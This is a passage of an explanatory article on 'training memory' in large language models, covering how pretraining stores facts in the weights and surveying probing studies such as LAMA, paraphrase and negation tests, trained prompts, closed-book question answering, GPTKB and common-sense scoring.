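# Training memory in large language models: what pretraining stores in the weights, and how well it is recalled

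## What training memory means and what is said to be in it

Training memory is the knowledge that a large language model acquires during pretraining and stores in its weights, the numbers inside the model that training sets. Suppose a model with no access to a search engine or documents receives the prompt "The capital of France is" and continues with "Paris". The answer came from the weights, because the prompt doesn't contain it. If the prompt had begun with an encyclopedia article on France, the model could have copied the answer from the article.

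Hardly anyone doubts that language models have this kind of memory. Researchers disagree about what it contains and how reliably a model can recall it, and some of these disagreements arise from different meanings of "contains".

### How text becomes weights

A language model assigns probabilities to words. In pretraining, the first stage of its training, developers feed it a very large body of text and have it predict words that it cannot see. (Strictly, models read and predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but the difference rarely matters here.) Most current models predict the next word from the words before it. The probability of a whole text $w_1, \dots, w_N$ is then the product of the probabilities of its words, each given what came earlier:

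$$p(w_1,\dots,w_N)=\prod_{t=1}^{N} p(w_t \mid w_{t-1},\dots,w_1)$$

Other models fill in a hidden, or masked, word anywhere in a passage, using the words on both sides of it. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) gives the example "Dante was born in ___ in the year 1265". BERT, which Google released in 2018, learned mainly this way, and much of the early research in this area relies on it.

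After each prediction, the training procedure compares the model's probabilities with the word in the text and adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more probable. Nobody marks which sentences contain facts. But weights that link Dante to Florence make sentences about Dante easier to predict, so the model learns facts as a by-product of prediction, along with grammar and much else. The larger version of BERT has 340 million weights, and today's models have far more. No single weight is an entry for Dante, as a row in a database would be. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes such knowledge as something the model reconstructs while it runs.

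What happens while it runs is roughly this. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. At every layer the model computes a vector, a long list of numbers, for each word it is reading. This vector is the word's activation, or hidden state, at that layer. Each layer has two main parts. Attention lets the vector for one word take in information from the vectors of other words, so that the vector at "is" can come to reflect both "capital" and "France". The feed-forward part then transforms each word's vector separately, without reference to its neighbours. At the top of the stack the model converts the last vector $\mathbf{h}$ into a probability for every word in its vocabulary:

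$$p(\text{next word}) = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathbf{W}\mathbf{h}+\mathbf{b})$$

Here $\mathbf{W}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ are weights, and the softmax function turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to one. Many researchers suspect that facts are stored mostly in the feed-forward parts, but *The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026) also describes a rival hypothesis that favours attention.

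A model's weights stay the same whatever it reads. Its activations depend on both the weights and the current context, and the system normally discards them when the request ends (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half*). The context consists of the prompt, any documents or tool results, and whatever the model has written so far.

### Where the term comes from

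The term "training memory" comes from *An In-depth Survey of Large Language Model-based Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Zhao, Jin and Cheng, 2023). An agent here is a system that uses a language model to plan and act, often with tools such as web search. Zhao and colleagues start from the textbook division of human memory into sensory, short-term and long-term memory. Long-term memory splits into episodic memory, for events a person has lived through, and semantic memory, for facts not tied to any particular event.

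They then revise this division for agents, dropping sensory memory because they regard it as merely the form in which inputs enter the system. They add training memory, the "knowledge and facts that a model learns during the pre-training process" and keeps in its weights. Short-term memory, which they compare to human working memory, covers temporary material such as the examples in a prompt and the model's intermediate results. Long-term memory is an external store, such as a database of past conversations, that the agent searches as needed.

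In this scheme, "long-term" memory is stored outside the model, and the weights have a category of their own even though they outlast any single conversation. This differs from psychology, where knowing the capital of France counts as long-term memory, specifically semantic memory. The separation is practical because an agent can add a line to a database in the middle of a task, but ordinary use doesn't change its weights. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, ChatGPT could not say where the film *Oppenheimer* had its global premiere, because the film was newer than the model's training text.

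Later surveys mostly use other names. *Rethinking Memory in AI* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contrasts parametric memory with contextual memory. *AI Meets Brain* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes parametric memory from working memory (the context) and external memory. *Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds a fourth category for records of an agent's own past events. Jia and colleagues prefer "implicit memory", a psychological term for memories that people use without being aware of them, and compare the weights to the neocortex, the part of the brain that slowly accumulates general knowledge. The term fits a little awkwardly, since a person who names the capital of France is normally aware of remembering it.

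The definitions also differ in which stages of training they cover. Zhao and colleagues count only what a model learns in pretraining. Du and colleagues, like Liang and colleagues, also count what it learns in post-training, the later stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. This distinction is hard to apply in practice because many experiments use released models that have been through both stages. *From Parameters to Answers* (2026), for example, reports experiments on how released models use stored associations, and states explicitly that they do not show at which stage a model learned a given fact. A fact like the capital of France almost certainly came from pretraining. Confirming the source of a rarer fact requires either a model that has had no post-training or a public record of the training text.

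Training memory in the narrow sense means only the weights, but some usage is broader. Huang and colleagues use "internal memory" for both weights and hidden states, and *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extends "parametric memory" to activations and the caches that store them. The broader definition may suit engineers who want one term for everything inside the model. But it blurs the contrast in the France example, because a model that had just read the answer in its prompt would also be drawing on parametric memory.

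Han and colleagues use terms from cognitive science to frame design questions, but they caution that these terms are not evidence that a language model's memory works like a person's.

### The kinds of knowledge

Zhao and colleagues write that models can learn five kinds of knowledge in pretraining: world, relational, common-sense, semantic and syntactic. They cite one to three studies for each.

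*World knowledge* consists of facts about people, places, events and things, such as where the band Oasis played its first gig (the Boardwalk club) (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020, *A Primer in BERTology*, a review of research on how BERT works).

*Relational knowledge* is the part of world knowledge that can be written as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (France, capital, Paris). Zhao and colleagues cite a 2021 review by Safavi and Koutra, and work by Petroni and colleagues, who took many of their test facts from Wikidata, a public database of such triples. Much world knowledge, such as the causes of the First World War, is hard to write as triples.

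*Common-sense knowledge* is what nearly everyone knows about ordinary things but seldom says, for example that a car has to be present to be washed. This makes it difficult to learn from text, because a model has to pick it up from sentences whose writers take it for granted. The three studies cited here range from a 2019 paper on mining common-sense facts from pretrained models to a 2023 investigation of ChatGPT.

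*Syntactic knowledge* is knowledge of how words combine into sentences. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb agrees with "keys" even though "cabinet" is closer. Chiang, Huang and Lee (2020) followed ALBERT, a relative of BERT, through its pretraining.

These categories overlap. Relational facts are by definition a subset of world knowledge, and common sense can also be expressed as triples, such as (knife, used for, cutting). Petroni and colleagues drew some of their test items from ConceptNet, a database of everyday relations between concepts. *Pre-trained Models for Natural Language Processing* (2020) uses a coarser division into linguistic knowledge, which includes verb agreement, and world knowledge, which includes both relational and common-sense knowledge.

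The fifth item on the list, semantic knowledge, is the hardest to define. The only study Zhao and colleagues cite for it is a 2023 paper on GraspGPT, a system that uses a language model's knowledge to help a robot grasp objects in a way that suits the task. That knowledge could as easily be called common sense. Linguists use "semantic" for the meanings of words and sentences, while in psychology semantic memory covers factual knowledge in general. Because the boundary is unsettled and most of what people call semantic knowledge belongs to world knowledge or common sense, there is little to gain from testing it separately.

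Pretraining also gives models skills, such as translating or continuing a pattern, that people wouldn't normally call knowing a fact. Zhang and colleagues define knowledge as facts or relations that a model can reproduce stably and that someone can check, and ability as the procedures that a task calls for. Syntax falls between the two. A model can apply verb agreement, writing "are" after "the keys to the cabinet", whether or not it can state the rule.

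### Encoded, recalled, used

Having listed the kinds of knowledge, Zhao and colleagues conclude that an agent "can implicitly recall this knowledge to enhance the model's performance". They cite nothing further for this step. Yet the studies in their list are mostly about what a model has learned, and it does not follow from a model's having learned something that an agent will bring it to bear. Three questions are in play, and the literature often runs them together:

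- Is the knowledge encoded, that is, present in the weights at all?
- Can the model recall it when someone asks?
- Does the model use it when a task depends on it and nobody asks?

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) separates encoding from recall. A model that gets a factual question wrong may never have stored the fact (an empty shelf), or may have stored it but be unable to retrieve it from that question (a lost key). A test that only counts right answers cannot distinguish these cases. An empty shelf calls for more or better pretraining, while a lost key calls for changes to later training or to how people use the model. In the paper's Oasis example, a model might complete a passage about the band with the name of the club, but fail when someone asks which famous band played its first gig there. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as encoded if the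 model reproduces it in at least one favourable context, and as known only if the model answers correctly across different wordings and in both directions.

Researchers apply different standards when they say that a model "knows" a fact. Petroni and colleagues said that a model knows a fact if it correctly fills the blank in a sentence that expresses it. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, point out that a model can meet this standard and still fail on a paraphrase: it may continue "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin", but give "Hamburg" after "The city which is the capital of Germany is called". Some researchers therefore require correct answers across paraphrases, and others also require the model to get logical consequences right. Fierro and colleagues connect the stricter standards to a philosophical account on which a belief must fit with everything that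 follows from it. On that account, it is doubtful that a model knows Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami if it does not also know that he lives in Miami.

A model can also answer correctly without having stored the fact. It might guess that a minor poet was born in an Italian city because the poet's name sounds Italian. It might also work the answer out from other facts, especially if it first writes out intermediate steps, which researchers call thinking or chain of thought. For this reason, Calderon and colleagues switch thinking off when they test for encoding.

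Using a stored fact is also distinct from recalling it. One example is a question first posted on Mastodon, which *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) uses as a test case. The user wants to wash a car, the car wash is 50 metres away, and the question is whether to walk or drive. The answer is to drive, because, as *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) explains, the car has to be there to be washed. Asking a model whether a car must be at the car wash to be washed would test recall. The original question doesn't mention that requirement, and the short distance suggests walking, so a model could pass the recall test and still answer this question wrongly.

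For agents, the ability to use stored knowledge matters most, because the people who give them tasks leave most of the background unsaid. "Implicitly recall" must also refer to this use if it is to mean more than ordinary question answering. The distinction between using knowledge and answering questions about it matters most for facts and common sense. It matters less for syntax, because a model that writes a grammatical sentence is already using what it learned.

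### Two families of test

Researchers look for training memory in two main ways. A behavioural probe uses the model as it is and examines only the words or probabilities it produces. For example, Petroni and colleagues turn a triple into a sentence with a blank and check how high the model ranks the right word among about 21,000 candidates. A probing classifier is a small separate model trained on the language model's internal activations. Researchers record these activations as the language model processes many sentences, then train the classifier to predict a property from them, such as whether the subject is singular or plural. They test the classifier on sentences left out of its training.

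A behavioural probe may fail because of how the question is worded. A classifier's success shows that the information is present in the activations, but the language model may not use it to choose its next word, and the classifier may have learned part of the task itself. Ye and colleagues also object that studies using either method rarely check whether the fact was in the training text.

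## Facts about the world: fill-in-the-blank and closed-book questions

Petroni and colleagues published LAMA (Language Model Analysis), a test of factual knowledge, in 2019. Most later tests were either modeled on it or designed to challenge it. At the time, people often built large databases of facts by using software to extract triples from text, and errors tended to accumulate in the process. Petroni and colleagues wanted to know whether a pretrained language model could do as well with no further training.

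### The LAMA test

The test facts about the world come from three sources. Google-RE is a set of facts that people extracted by hand from Wikipedia, and LAMA uses 5,527 of them, covering dates of birth and places of birth and death. T-REx is a much larger set of Wikidata triples with matching Wikipedia sentences. LAMA uses 41 of its relations, such as "capital of" and "native language", with up to 1,000 facts for each. SQuAD is a set of reading-comprehension questions about Wikipedia articles. Petroni and colleagues chose 305 that make sense without the article and rewrote them by hand, so that "Who developed the theory of relativity?" became "The theory of relativity was developed by ___". (LAMA also has a common-sense part, from ConceptNet.)

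*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* tests each relation in Google-RE and T-REx with one manually written template, such as "[subject] was born in [object]", with the object left blank. The test includes only facts whose answer is a single token, because scoring longer answers would have required more choices about how models generate text. The six models had vocabularies of very different sizes, and it is harder to rank the right word first among 800,000 words than among 30,000. Every model therefore had to choose from the roughly 21,000 words that all the vocabularies shared.

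The score is precision at $k$, or P@$k$: the share of facts for which the right word is among the model's $k$ most probable words. They computed it for each relation and then averaged over the relations:

$$P@k=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{\mathcal{R}\in\mathcal{D}}\frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{(s,o)\in\mathcal{R}}\mathbb{1}\big[\mathrm{rank}(o\mid s)\le k\big]$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the set of relations, $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of facts for one relation, and the last term is 1 if the listed answer $o$ for subject $s$ ranks in the top $k$ and 0 otherwise. Here are four real completions by BERT-large, the larger version of BERT:

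| Sentence | Listed answer | Top five words, in order | Rank of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adolphe Adam died in ___ | Paris | Paris, London, Vienna, Berlin, Brussels | 1 |
| Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in ___ | Florence | Rome, Florence, Naples, Milan, Bologna | 2 |
| Joe Cocker is represented by music label ___ | Capitol | EMI, BMG, Universal, Capitol, Columbia | 4 |
| Dani Alves plays with ___ | Barcelona | Santos, Porto, Sporting, Brazil, Portugal | below 5 |

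If these four sentences were the whole test, P@1 would be 25%, P@2 50% and P@5 75%. The last result is a little harsh, since Alves also played for Brazil.

For comparison, Petroni and colleagues scored some older methods. The crudest always gives the most common answer for the relation. A relation extractor, which is a program that reads sentences and outputs triples, received the very Wikipedia sentences that state the test facts. In its more generous version, it got credit for the right object even if it had attached that object to the wrong subject. For the SQuAD questions the comparison was DrQA, a supervised system that searches Wikipedia and picks an answer out of the articles it finds. The P@1 scores, in percent, were:

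| Source | Facts | Most common answer | Older system | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE | 5,527 | 4.4 | 7.6 (extractor) | 10.5 |
| T-REx, all relations | 34,039 | 22.0 | 33.8 (extractor) | 32.3 |
| T-REx, one object per subject and one subject per object | 937 | 1.8 | 10.0 (extractor) | 74.5 |
| T-REx, many subjects share an object | 20,006 | 23.9 | 33.8 (extractor) | 34.2 |
| T-REx, many objects per subject | 13,096 | 22.0 | 36.7 (extractor) | 24.3 |
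| SQuAD | 305 | – | 37.5 (DrQA) | 17.4 |

BERT-large had the best overall score of the six language models on each source, and it roughly matched an extractor that was given sentences containing the answers. BERT had probably been trained on the same sentences, since its training text included Wikipedia, but it had to answer without them.

Scores vary widely by type of relation. The 74.5% covers only two relations, "capital" and "capital of". On relations where a subject has many valid objects, BERT-large barely beat a baseline that always gives the same answer. This is partly because of the scoring, which removes other valid answers from the ranking only if they are in the data. For "Kenya maintains diplomatic relations with ___", the model ranked India above Uganda, the listed answer, although Kenya has relations with both. BERT-large scored lowest on dates of birth, at 1.4%, below the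 1.9% for always giving the most common date.

On the SQuAD questions, DrQA was far ahead at P@1, but the gap narrowed at P@10, where BERT-large scored 57.1% and DrQA 63.5%. The P@10 comparison overstates BERT-large's knowledge. In the Conti example, its top five words are all large Italian cities, which a model can guess without knowing anything about Conti.

Petroni and colleagues themselves warned that BERT might have learned which words tend to occur together, without "understanding" the sentences. They also found that BERT-large scored better when the object of a fact appeared often in the training text, but not when the subject did. A model that often guesses common answers would show roughly this pattern.

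### Guessing from names and common answers

Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) reported in *E-BERT* that BERT correctly answered that the actor Jean Marais spoke French. This is less impressive given that BERT also answered that Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name, spoke Italian, and gave Spanish as the native language of Sylvia Lopez, another French-speaking actor.

To measure the effect, they removed the easy questions from LAMA and named the remainder LAMA-UHN, for "unhelpful names". One filter removed facts whose answer is part of the subject's name, as in "Apple Watch is produced by Apple". It removed 12% of all facts and 81% of those about manufacturers. The other filter prompted BERT to check whether a person's first or last name was common in a particular language, city or country, and removed the fact if BERT's response pointed to the right answer. BERT-large's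 score on Google-RE and T-REx together fell from 30.6% to 23.0%.

Another result in the paper suggests that the fall didn't happen only because the remaining questions were harder. Poerner and colleagues tested a version of the smaller model, BERT-base, that received a vector for the person or thing in place of the written name. Its score fell only from 29.1% to 28.2%, while the score of ordinary BERT-base fell from 29.2% to 20.2%. The remaining questions were therefore not much harder for a model that couldn't rely on spelling.

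Besides using clues in names, a model can guess the most common answer. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, pointed out that more than half of the listed answers for "native language" are French. They added a stricter score, which computes accuracy separately for each distinct answer and then averages the results, so French counts no more than Malayalam. Always giving the most common answer scores 22.0% on T-REx under the ordinary measure but 2.2% under the stricter one. BERT-large falls only from 32.3% to 25.7%, so it was doing much more than repeating the most common answer.

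Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, were more sceptical. They built a dataset, WIKI-UNI, with the same 41 relations as T-REx but with every answer equally frequent within a relation. The five most common answers to each relation covered 7.8% of its facts on average. BERT-large's five most common predictions still covered 52%, about as many as on LAMA, and its P@1 fell from 30.4% on LAMA to 16.5%. The model also gave a similar spread of answers when the subject was left blank, as in "___ was born in ___". They concluded that BERT was mostly doing "guided guessing", where the template largely determines the range of answers and the subject slightly shifts the choice.

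The subject mattered quite a lot even on WIKI-UNI, where BERT-large got 16.5% and giving the same answer every time would earn at most about 1.7%. Bias also need not explain the whole fall, because balancing the answers brings in more facts about rarer places and things, which a model is less likely to have learned. Still, the LAMA scores were clearly too high. Veseli, Singhania and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language Models for Knowledge Base Completion*, reached the same conclusion with a random sample of over 3.9 million Wikidata facts. They found that earlier benchmarks had overestimated recall because they often tested only popular subjects.

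### Changing the wording

LAMA can also underestimate what a model has stored, because a model may fail on a clumsy template and succeed on a better one. BERT completed "DirectX is developed by ___" with Intel, but correctly completed "DirectX is created by ___" with Microsoft. Jiang and colleagues generated templates automatically by collecting phrases that link subjects and objects in Wikipedia sentences, and by paraphrasing templates through translation into German and back. They chose the best ones using a separate set of Wikidata facts. The best single templates raised BERT-large's score on T-REx from 32.3% to 39.4%, and a weighted combination of templates raised it to 43.9%.

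Small changes to a template's wording made a large difference. Replacing "plays in" with "plays at" in the template for a sports player's position raised accuracy on that relation by 23 points. Some gains came from fixing a mismatch between the template and the answer. Adolphs, Dhuliawala and Hofmann (2021) noted in *How to Query Language Models?* that LAMA's template for religion, "is affiliated with the ___ religion", calls for an adjective such as "Islamic", while the listed answers are nouns such as "Islam".

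Other gains are suspicious. Cao and colleagues list some of the automatically found templates that did best. For the place where a person worked, "was born in" scored 40.3% and "used to work in" scored 11.0%. The birthplace template scored higher because it steers the model towards cities that are common answers in the test, not because it is a better way of asking where someone worked.

Another way to study wording is to check whether a model gives the same answer when a statement is paraphrased. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, wrote and collected 328 templates for 38 relations, about nine for each, and had people check that they were paraphrases. They counted how often the model gave the same top answer, right or wrong, to each pair of templates for a fact. They made the task easier by limiting the model to the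 possible answers for the relation. BERT-large gave the same answer for 61.1% of pairs. It gave the birthplace of the Dutch statesman Adriaan Pauw as Amsterdam (correct) when the sentence used "was born in", Madagascar with "is native to" and Luxembourg with "is a ___-born person".

How much BERT-large knows therefore depends heavily on what counts as knowing a fact. It got 48.1% of the facts right with LAMA's original template, 65.7% with at least one of the templates, and 29.5% with all of them. The distinction between encoding and recall would predict the gap between the last two figures, but some of the 65.7% must be luck, given nine attempts and a short list of candidates.

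Elazar and colleagues also tried to make BERT-base more consistent by training it further on sentences from three relations, with a penalty for answering paraphrases differently. On 25 other relations, the share of facts that it got right in every wording rose from 27.3% to 33.2%. Extra training without the penalty raised it to 30.9%, which is over half of the gain. *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models*, a 2022 study, found that two multilingual models were about as consistent as BERT in English but considerably less so in other languages.

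Wording still affects the scores of current models. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, a 2026 study, examined multiple-choice tests, which many benchmarks now use. Rewording only the wrong options lowered accuracy on a set of easy science questions by about 12 to 13% for models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights. Frontier models were also sensitive to phrasing.

### Negation and misleading hints

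Inserting "not" into a sentence should change the answer, unlike paraphrasing it. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, added negations to the LAMA sentences. BERT-large completed both "Platonism is named after ___" and "Platonism is not named after ___" with "Plato". Its top word stayed the same after negation in 45% of cases for the T-REx relations in which many subjects share an object, and in 42% of cases for SQuAD. The older models were mostly worse.

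This is good evidence that BERT was matching familiar word patterns, but it is less direct evidence about whether the fact is in the weights. Almost any name would correctly complete the negated sentence, so there is no particular fact to recall. Kassner and Schütze suspect that negated sentences are too rare in training text. They trained a new BERT on an artificial language of statements such as "x is good" and "x is not bad". It memorised the statements it had seen with about 90% accuracy but got only 20% right on new ones. After further training on sentences labelled true or false, it classified new ones perfectly.

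Their other experiment casts more doubt on whether the stored facts can be relied on. They took only questions that BERT-large had answered correctly and put a misleading word in front, as in "Microsoft? Lexus is owned by ___". The model then answered Microsoft instead of Toyota. When the misleading word was a plausible wrong answer that BERT had itself ranked highly, accuracy dropped from 100% to about 40% on the T-REx relations in which many subjects share an object. An unrelated random word caused a drop of only 22 points. Putting 20 neutral sentences between the misleading word and the question reduced the drop to 41 points. The misleading words were chosen as worst cases, but they show that a model can produce a fact in one context and fail to produce it in another that would not mislead a person.

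### Prompts that learn the answers

Researchers looking for better templates then used a training procedure to write them. AutoPrompt (2020) picks the words that make the right answers most probable on a set of training facts. The resulting templates are often gibberish. For the office that a person held, AutoPrompt produced "[subject] explorers voting municipal → consecrated ___", and BERT answered "bishop" for every test item.

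Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, went further and dropped words altogether. Their method, OptiPrompt, leaves BERT's weights alone and trains a few vectors that stand where the words of the template would be. For each relation, training searches for the vectors $v$ that give the right answers the highest average log probability:

$$v^{*}=\arg\max_{v}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(o_i\mid s_i, v)$$

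Here $n$ is the number of training facts for the relation, and $s_i$ and $o_i$ are the subject and object of the $i$-th fact. On T-REx this raised BERT-base to 48.6%, compared with 31.1% with LAMA's templates and 42.2% with AutoPrompt.

Zhong and colleagues showed that the extra correct answers need not have come from BERT, even though none of the training facts appeared in the test. They ran OptiPrompt on a copy of BERT with random weights, which had never been trained on any text, and still got some correct answers. The training facts contain patterns, such as which answer is most common for a relation, or that anything with "football" in its name is probably a member of FIFA. A simple word-counting classifier that learned only from the training facts, with no language model, got 24.6% of the LAMA facts right.

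To see how much of the improvement was genuine, they split the test into 10,546 "easy" facts, which some model could predict from the training facts alone, and 23,493 "hard" ones. OptiPrompt beat LAMA's templates by 34 points on the easy facts (75.6% against 41.5%) and by about 9 points on the hard ones (33.0% against 24.3%). Trained prompts therefore seem to bring out some facts that a plain template misses, though much of the overall gain comes from learning the test's regularities. The split is imperfect, since a better method might predict some of the hard facts from the training facts too.

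### Is the score a lower bound?

Petroni et al. argued that LAMA gives a lower bound on what a model knows, because they tried only one template per relation and a better one might bring out more facts. Jiang et al. and Adolphs et al. described their work as tightening this bound.

The argument accounts for only one of the two errors that the test can make. Let $K$ be the share of the test facts that the weights encode. The score $S$ misses some of these because of poor wording or unlucky context; call that share $M$. It also includes a share $G$ that the model got right without having stored the fact. Then

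$$S = K - M + G$$

and $S$ is a lower bound on $K$ only if $G$ is no larger than $M$. A LAMA score by itself reveals neither. The work on paraphrases shows that $M$ can be large, while the work on names, common answers and trained prompts shows the same for $G$. Searching for better prompts can also increase both $S$ and $G$, in which case the bound gets looser while appearing to get tighter.

When a prompt includes examples, it can be hard to tell whether a correct answer comes from the model's memory. Adolphs and colleagues put ten completed sentences for the same relation before the blank, choosing subjects similar to the one in question, and BERT-large's score on T-REx rose from 32.5% to 44.8%. They took this to mean that models contain more knowledge than earlier tests had found. In one of their examples, BERT-large completed "Rodmarton is a ___" with "farmer", but after reading "Nantmor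 is a village", it correctly answered "village" with a probability of over 75%. The added sentence contains the answer, so the model may have copied it. When given a random example about an airport instead, which did not contain the answer, BERT-large ranked "town" first and "village" second, which suggests that it had some idea what Rodmarton is. Cao and colleagues found that examples in the prompt mainly help BERT identify the right type of answer, such as a city, but did not help it choose the right city.

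The lower-bound claim is safest where guessing rarely works. On questions about capitals, the word-counting classifier of Zhong and colleagues got 0.3% right, while BERT-base got 68.0% with LAMA's template. That gap is hard to explain unless the weights store some link between countries and their capitals, but the link might only be that "France" and "Paris" often appear together. Ruling this out would require asking about countries whose most strongly associated city isn't the capital, such as Australia with Sydney, or asking several related questions about the same pair.

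A wrong answer is even weaker evidence of what a model has stored, because the fact may be missing from the weights or stored but not recalled. BERT-large ranked the correct word among its top 100 predictions for about 80% of the T-REx facts, and changing a single word of the template changed many of its first choices.

### Closed-book questions

By 2021, LAMA's main limits were known to be its one-word answers, fixed templates and small models. The scores from those years are now out of date, since current models are far larger and answer far more factual questions correctly. The test format has also changed. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) introduced closed-book question answering, in which a model must write an answer to an ordinary question without documents or search, as in a closed-book exam.

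"How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?" tested T5, a Google model trained to fill in missing stretches of text, in four sizes from 220 million to 11 billion weights. The researchers trained each one further on questions and answers, without the accompanying documents, from three datasets: Natural Questions and WebQuestions, which contain web search queries, and TriviaQA, which comes from quiz leagues. Scores rose with size on all three, from 25.9% to 32.6% on Natural Questions and from 29.1% to 50.1% on TriviaQA. T5's original training also included reading comprehension, but versions originally trained only on unlabelled text scored about the same.

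The largest model's score on TriviaQA rose to 60.5% when, before the question training, it was pretrained further on Wikipedia sentences with names and dates blanked out. The extra pretraining may have stored more facts or made existing ones easier to retrieve, but the test can't show which. The best version with this pretraining scored 42.8% on WebQuestions, slightly above the best system that searched documents (42.4%), but on Natural Questions it scored 35.2%, below the best such system's 41.5%.

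An answer counted as correct only if it matched a listed one almost exactly. Roberts and colleagues checked 150 Natural Questions answers that the automatic marking had rejected, and judged only 62% of them to be wrong. Some of the rest were right but worded differently, as when the model gave an actor's full name. Others were correct but not on the list, or answered questions whose correct answer depends on when they are asked. After correcting for these cases, they estimated the model's true score at 57.8%.

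Closed-book tests avoid LAMA's artificial templates but share its basic problems. The model still trains on questions that resemble the test, so its score may still partly reflect learned patterns. It also produces realistic-looking answers when it is uncertain, and some of those will be right by luck. *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (2021) found that another model, BART, had trouble both remembering details from a text and answering questions about the details it had remembered. A single score does not distinguish between these two failures.

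### Extracting a whole knowledge base

A fixed list of questions can only test knowledge that its designers thought to ask about. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) calls this availability bias. The alternative is to let the model supply the topics, as in GPTKB, the best-known project of this kind. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024) describes GPTKB's first version.

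The method starts from one subject, in this case the American engineer Vannevar Bush, and prompts the model to list facts about that subject as triples. The model then picks out the named people, places and things among the objects, and each becomes a new subject for the same prompt. This process repeats, and a later stage cleans up the results. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) reports that the first run, on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, stopped at ten steps from Bush after producing 101 million triples about 2.9 million entities, in 27 hours and for $3,500. For comparison, LAMA's T-REx part has about 34,000 triples.

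In *GPTKB v1.5*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with the larger GPT-4.1 for $14,000 and produced a browsable collection of 100 million triples. A model may use several names for one thing, or one name for several things, so *GPTKB 2.0* (2026) resolves names as the crawl proceeds. Its collection has 38.4 million triples about 1.6 million entities, and users can inspect how it grouped names. Giordano, Hu and Razniewski's *GPTKB Studio* (2026) lets anyone run a crawl from a web browser on a model and topic of their choice.

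As with LAMA, the prompt affects what comes out, so the project's first paper, *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, presents the result as a lower bound on the model's factual knowledge. That claim is harder to defend here because LAMA had a listed answer for every blank, whereas a crawl records whatever the model produces, including false triples. The paper describes the collection as what models "know (or believe)". A hundred million triples therefore show how much a model will assert. Finding out how much of it is true means checking the triples against an outside source, and many of the most interesting ones will not be in any existing database.

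## Common sense: scoring plausible and implausible statements

The fill-in-the-blank test LAMA also covers common sense, and its results on this part show why common sense is harder to test than facts. Petroni and colleagues took 11,458 triples covering 16 relations from ConceptNet, which began as a collection of everyday statements written by volunteers. For each triple, they found a statement containing both the subject and the object and blanked out the object.

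BERT-large ranked the listed word first for 19.2% of the blanks, compared with 32.3% on T-REx. Always giving the most common answer for each relation scored 4.8%. Some of BERT-large's completions suggest that 19.2% is too harsh:

| Sentence | Listed answer | Top five words, in order |
|---|---|---|
| A pond is for ___ | fish | swimming, fishing, bathing, fish, recreation |
| Typing requires ___ | speed | patience, precision, registration, accuracy, speed |
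| Time is ___ | finite | short, passing, precious, irrelevant, gone |
| Birds have ___ | feathers | wings, nests, feathers, died, eggs |

All four count as misses, though ponds can be used for swimming and birds do have wings. A country normally has one capital, but most common-sense questions have several right answers, so scoring against a single listed answer mostly tests whether the model's first choice matches the volunteer's. Many researchers therefore show the model complete statements and check whether it gives the plausible ones more probability than the implausible ones.

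### What people leave unsaid

Training text also suffers from reporting bias, meaning that people rarely write down what everyone knows and write a lot about what is unusual. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) notes that web text may seldom mention that grass is green, and that news stories mention plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, even though motorcycle crashes may well be more common. A model that simply copied these frequencies would give a distorted picture of the world.

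Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, found that pretrained models partly correct for this bias. Because the models generalised, they better estimated the plausibility of actions, outcomes and properties that are common but seldom mentioned. But they also overestimated the plausibility of very rare ones, which made the bias in the training text worse.

Colour is a convenient test because most objects have a typical colour, and writers tend to mention an object's colour when it is surprising (a black sheep, say). *The World of an Octopus* (2021) compared the colours that models predicted for objects with the colours that text reports, and found that the models' errors followed the reporting bias for each object. Training on images as well as text reduced this effect but did not remove it. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger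 octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, repeated the comparison with much larger models, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. They concluded that very large models trained only on text can overcome some reporting bias, at least the kind that comes from which words appear near each other.

### Scoring a triple

Feldman, Davison and Rush (2019), in *Commonsense Knowledge Mining from Pretrained Models*, tried to sort true triples from false ones using pretrained models with no further training. They turned each triple, such as (ferret, AtLocation, pet store), into a sentence. They wrote several templates per relation, generated variants with small grammatical changes, and kept the variant to which GPT-2, OpenAI's next-word predictor, gave the highest probability. This removes clumsy sentences such as "You are likely to find ferret in pet store".

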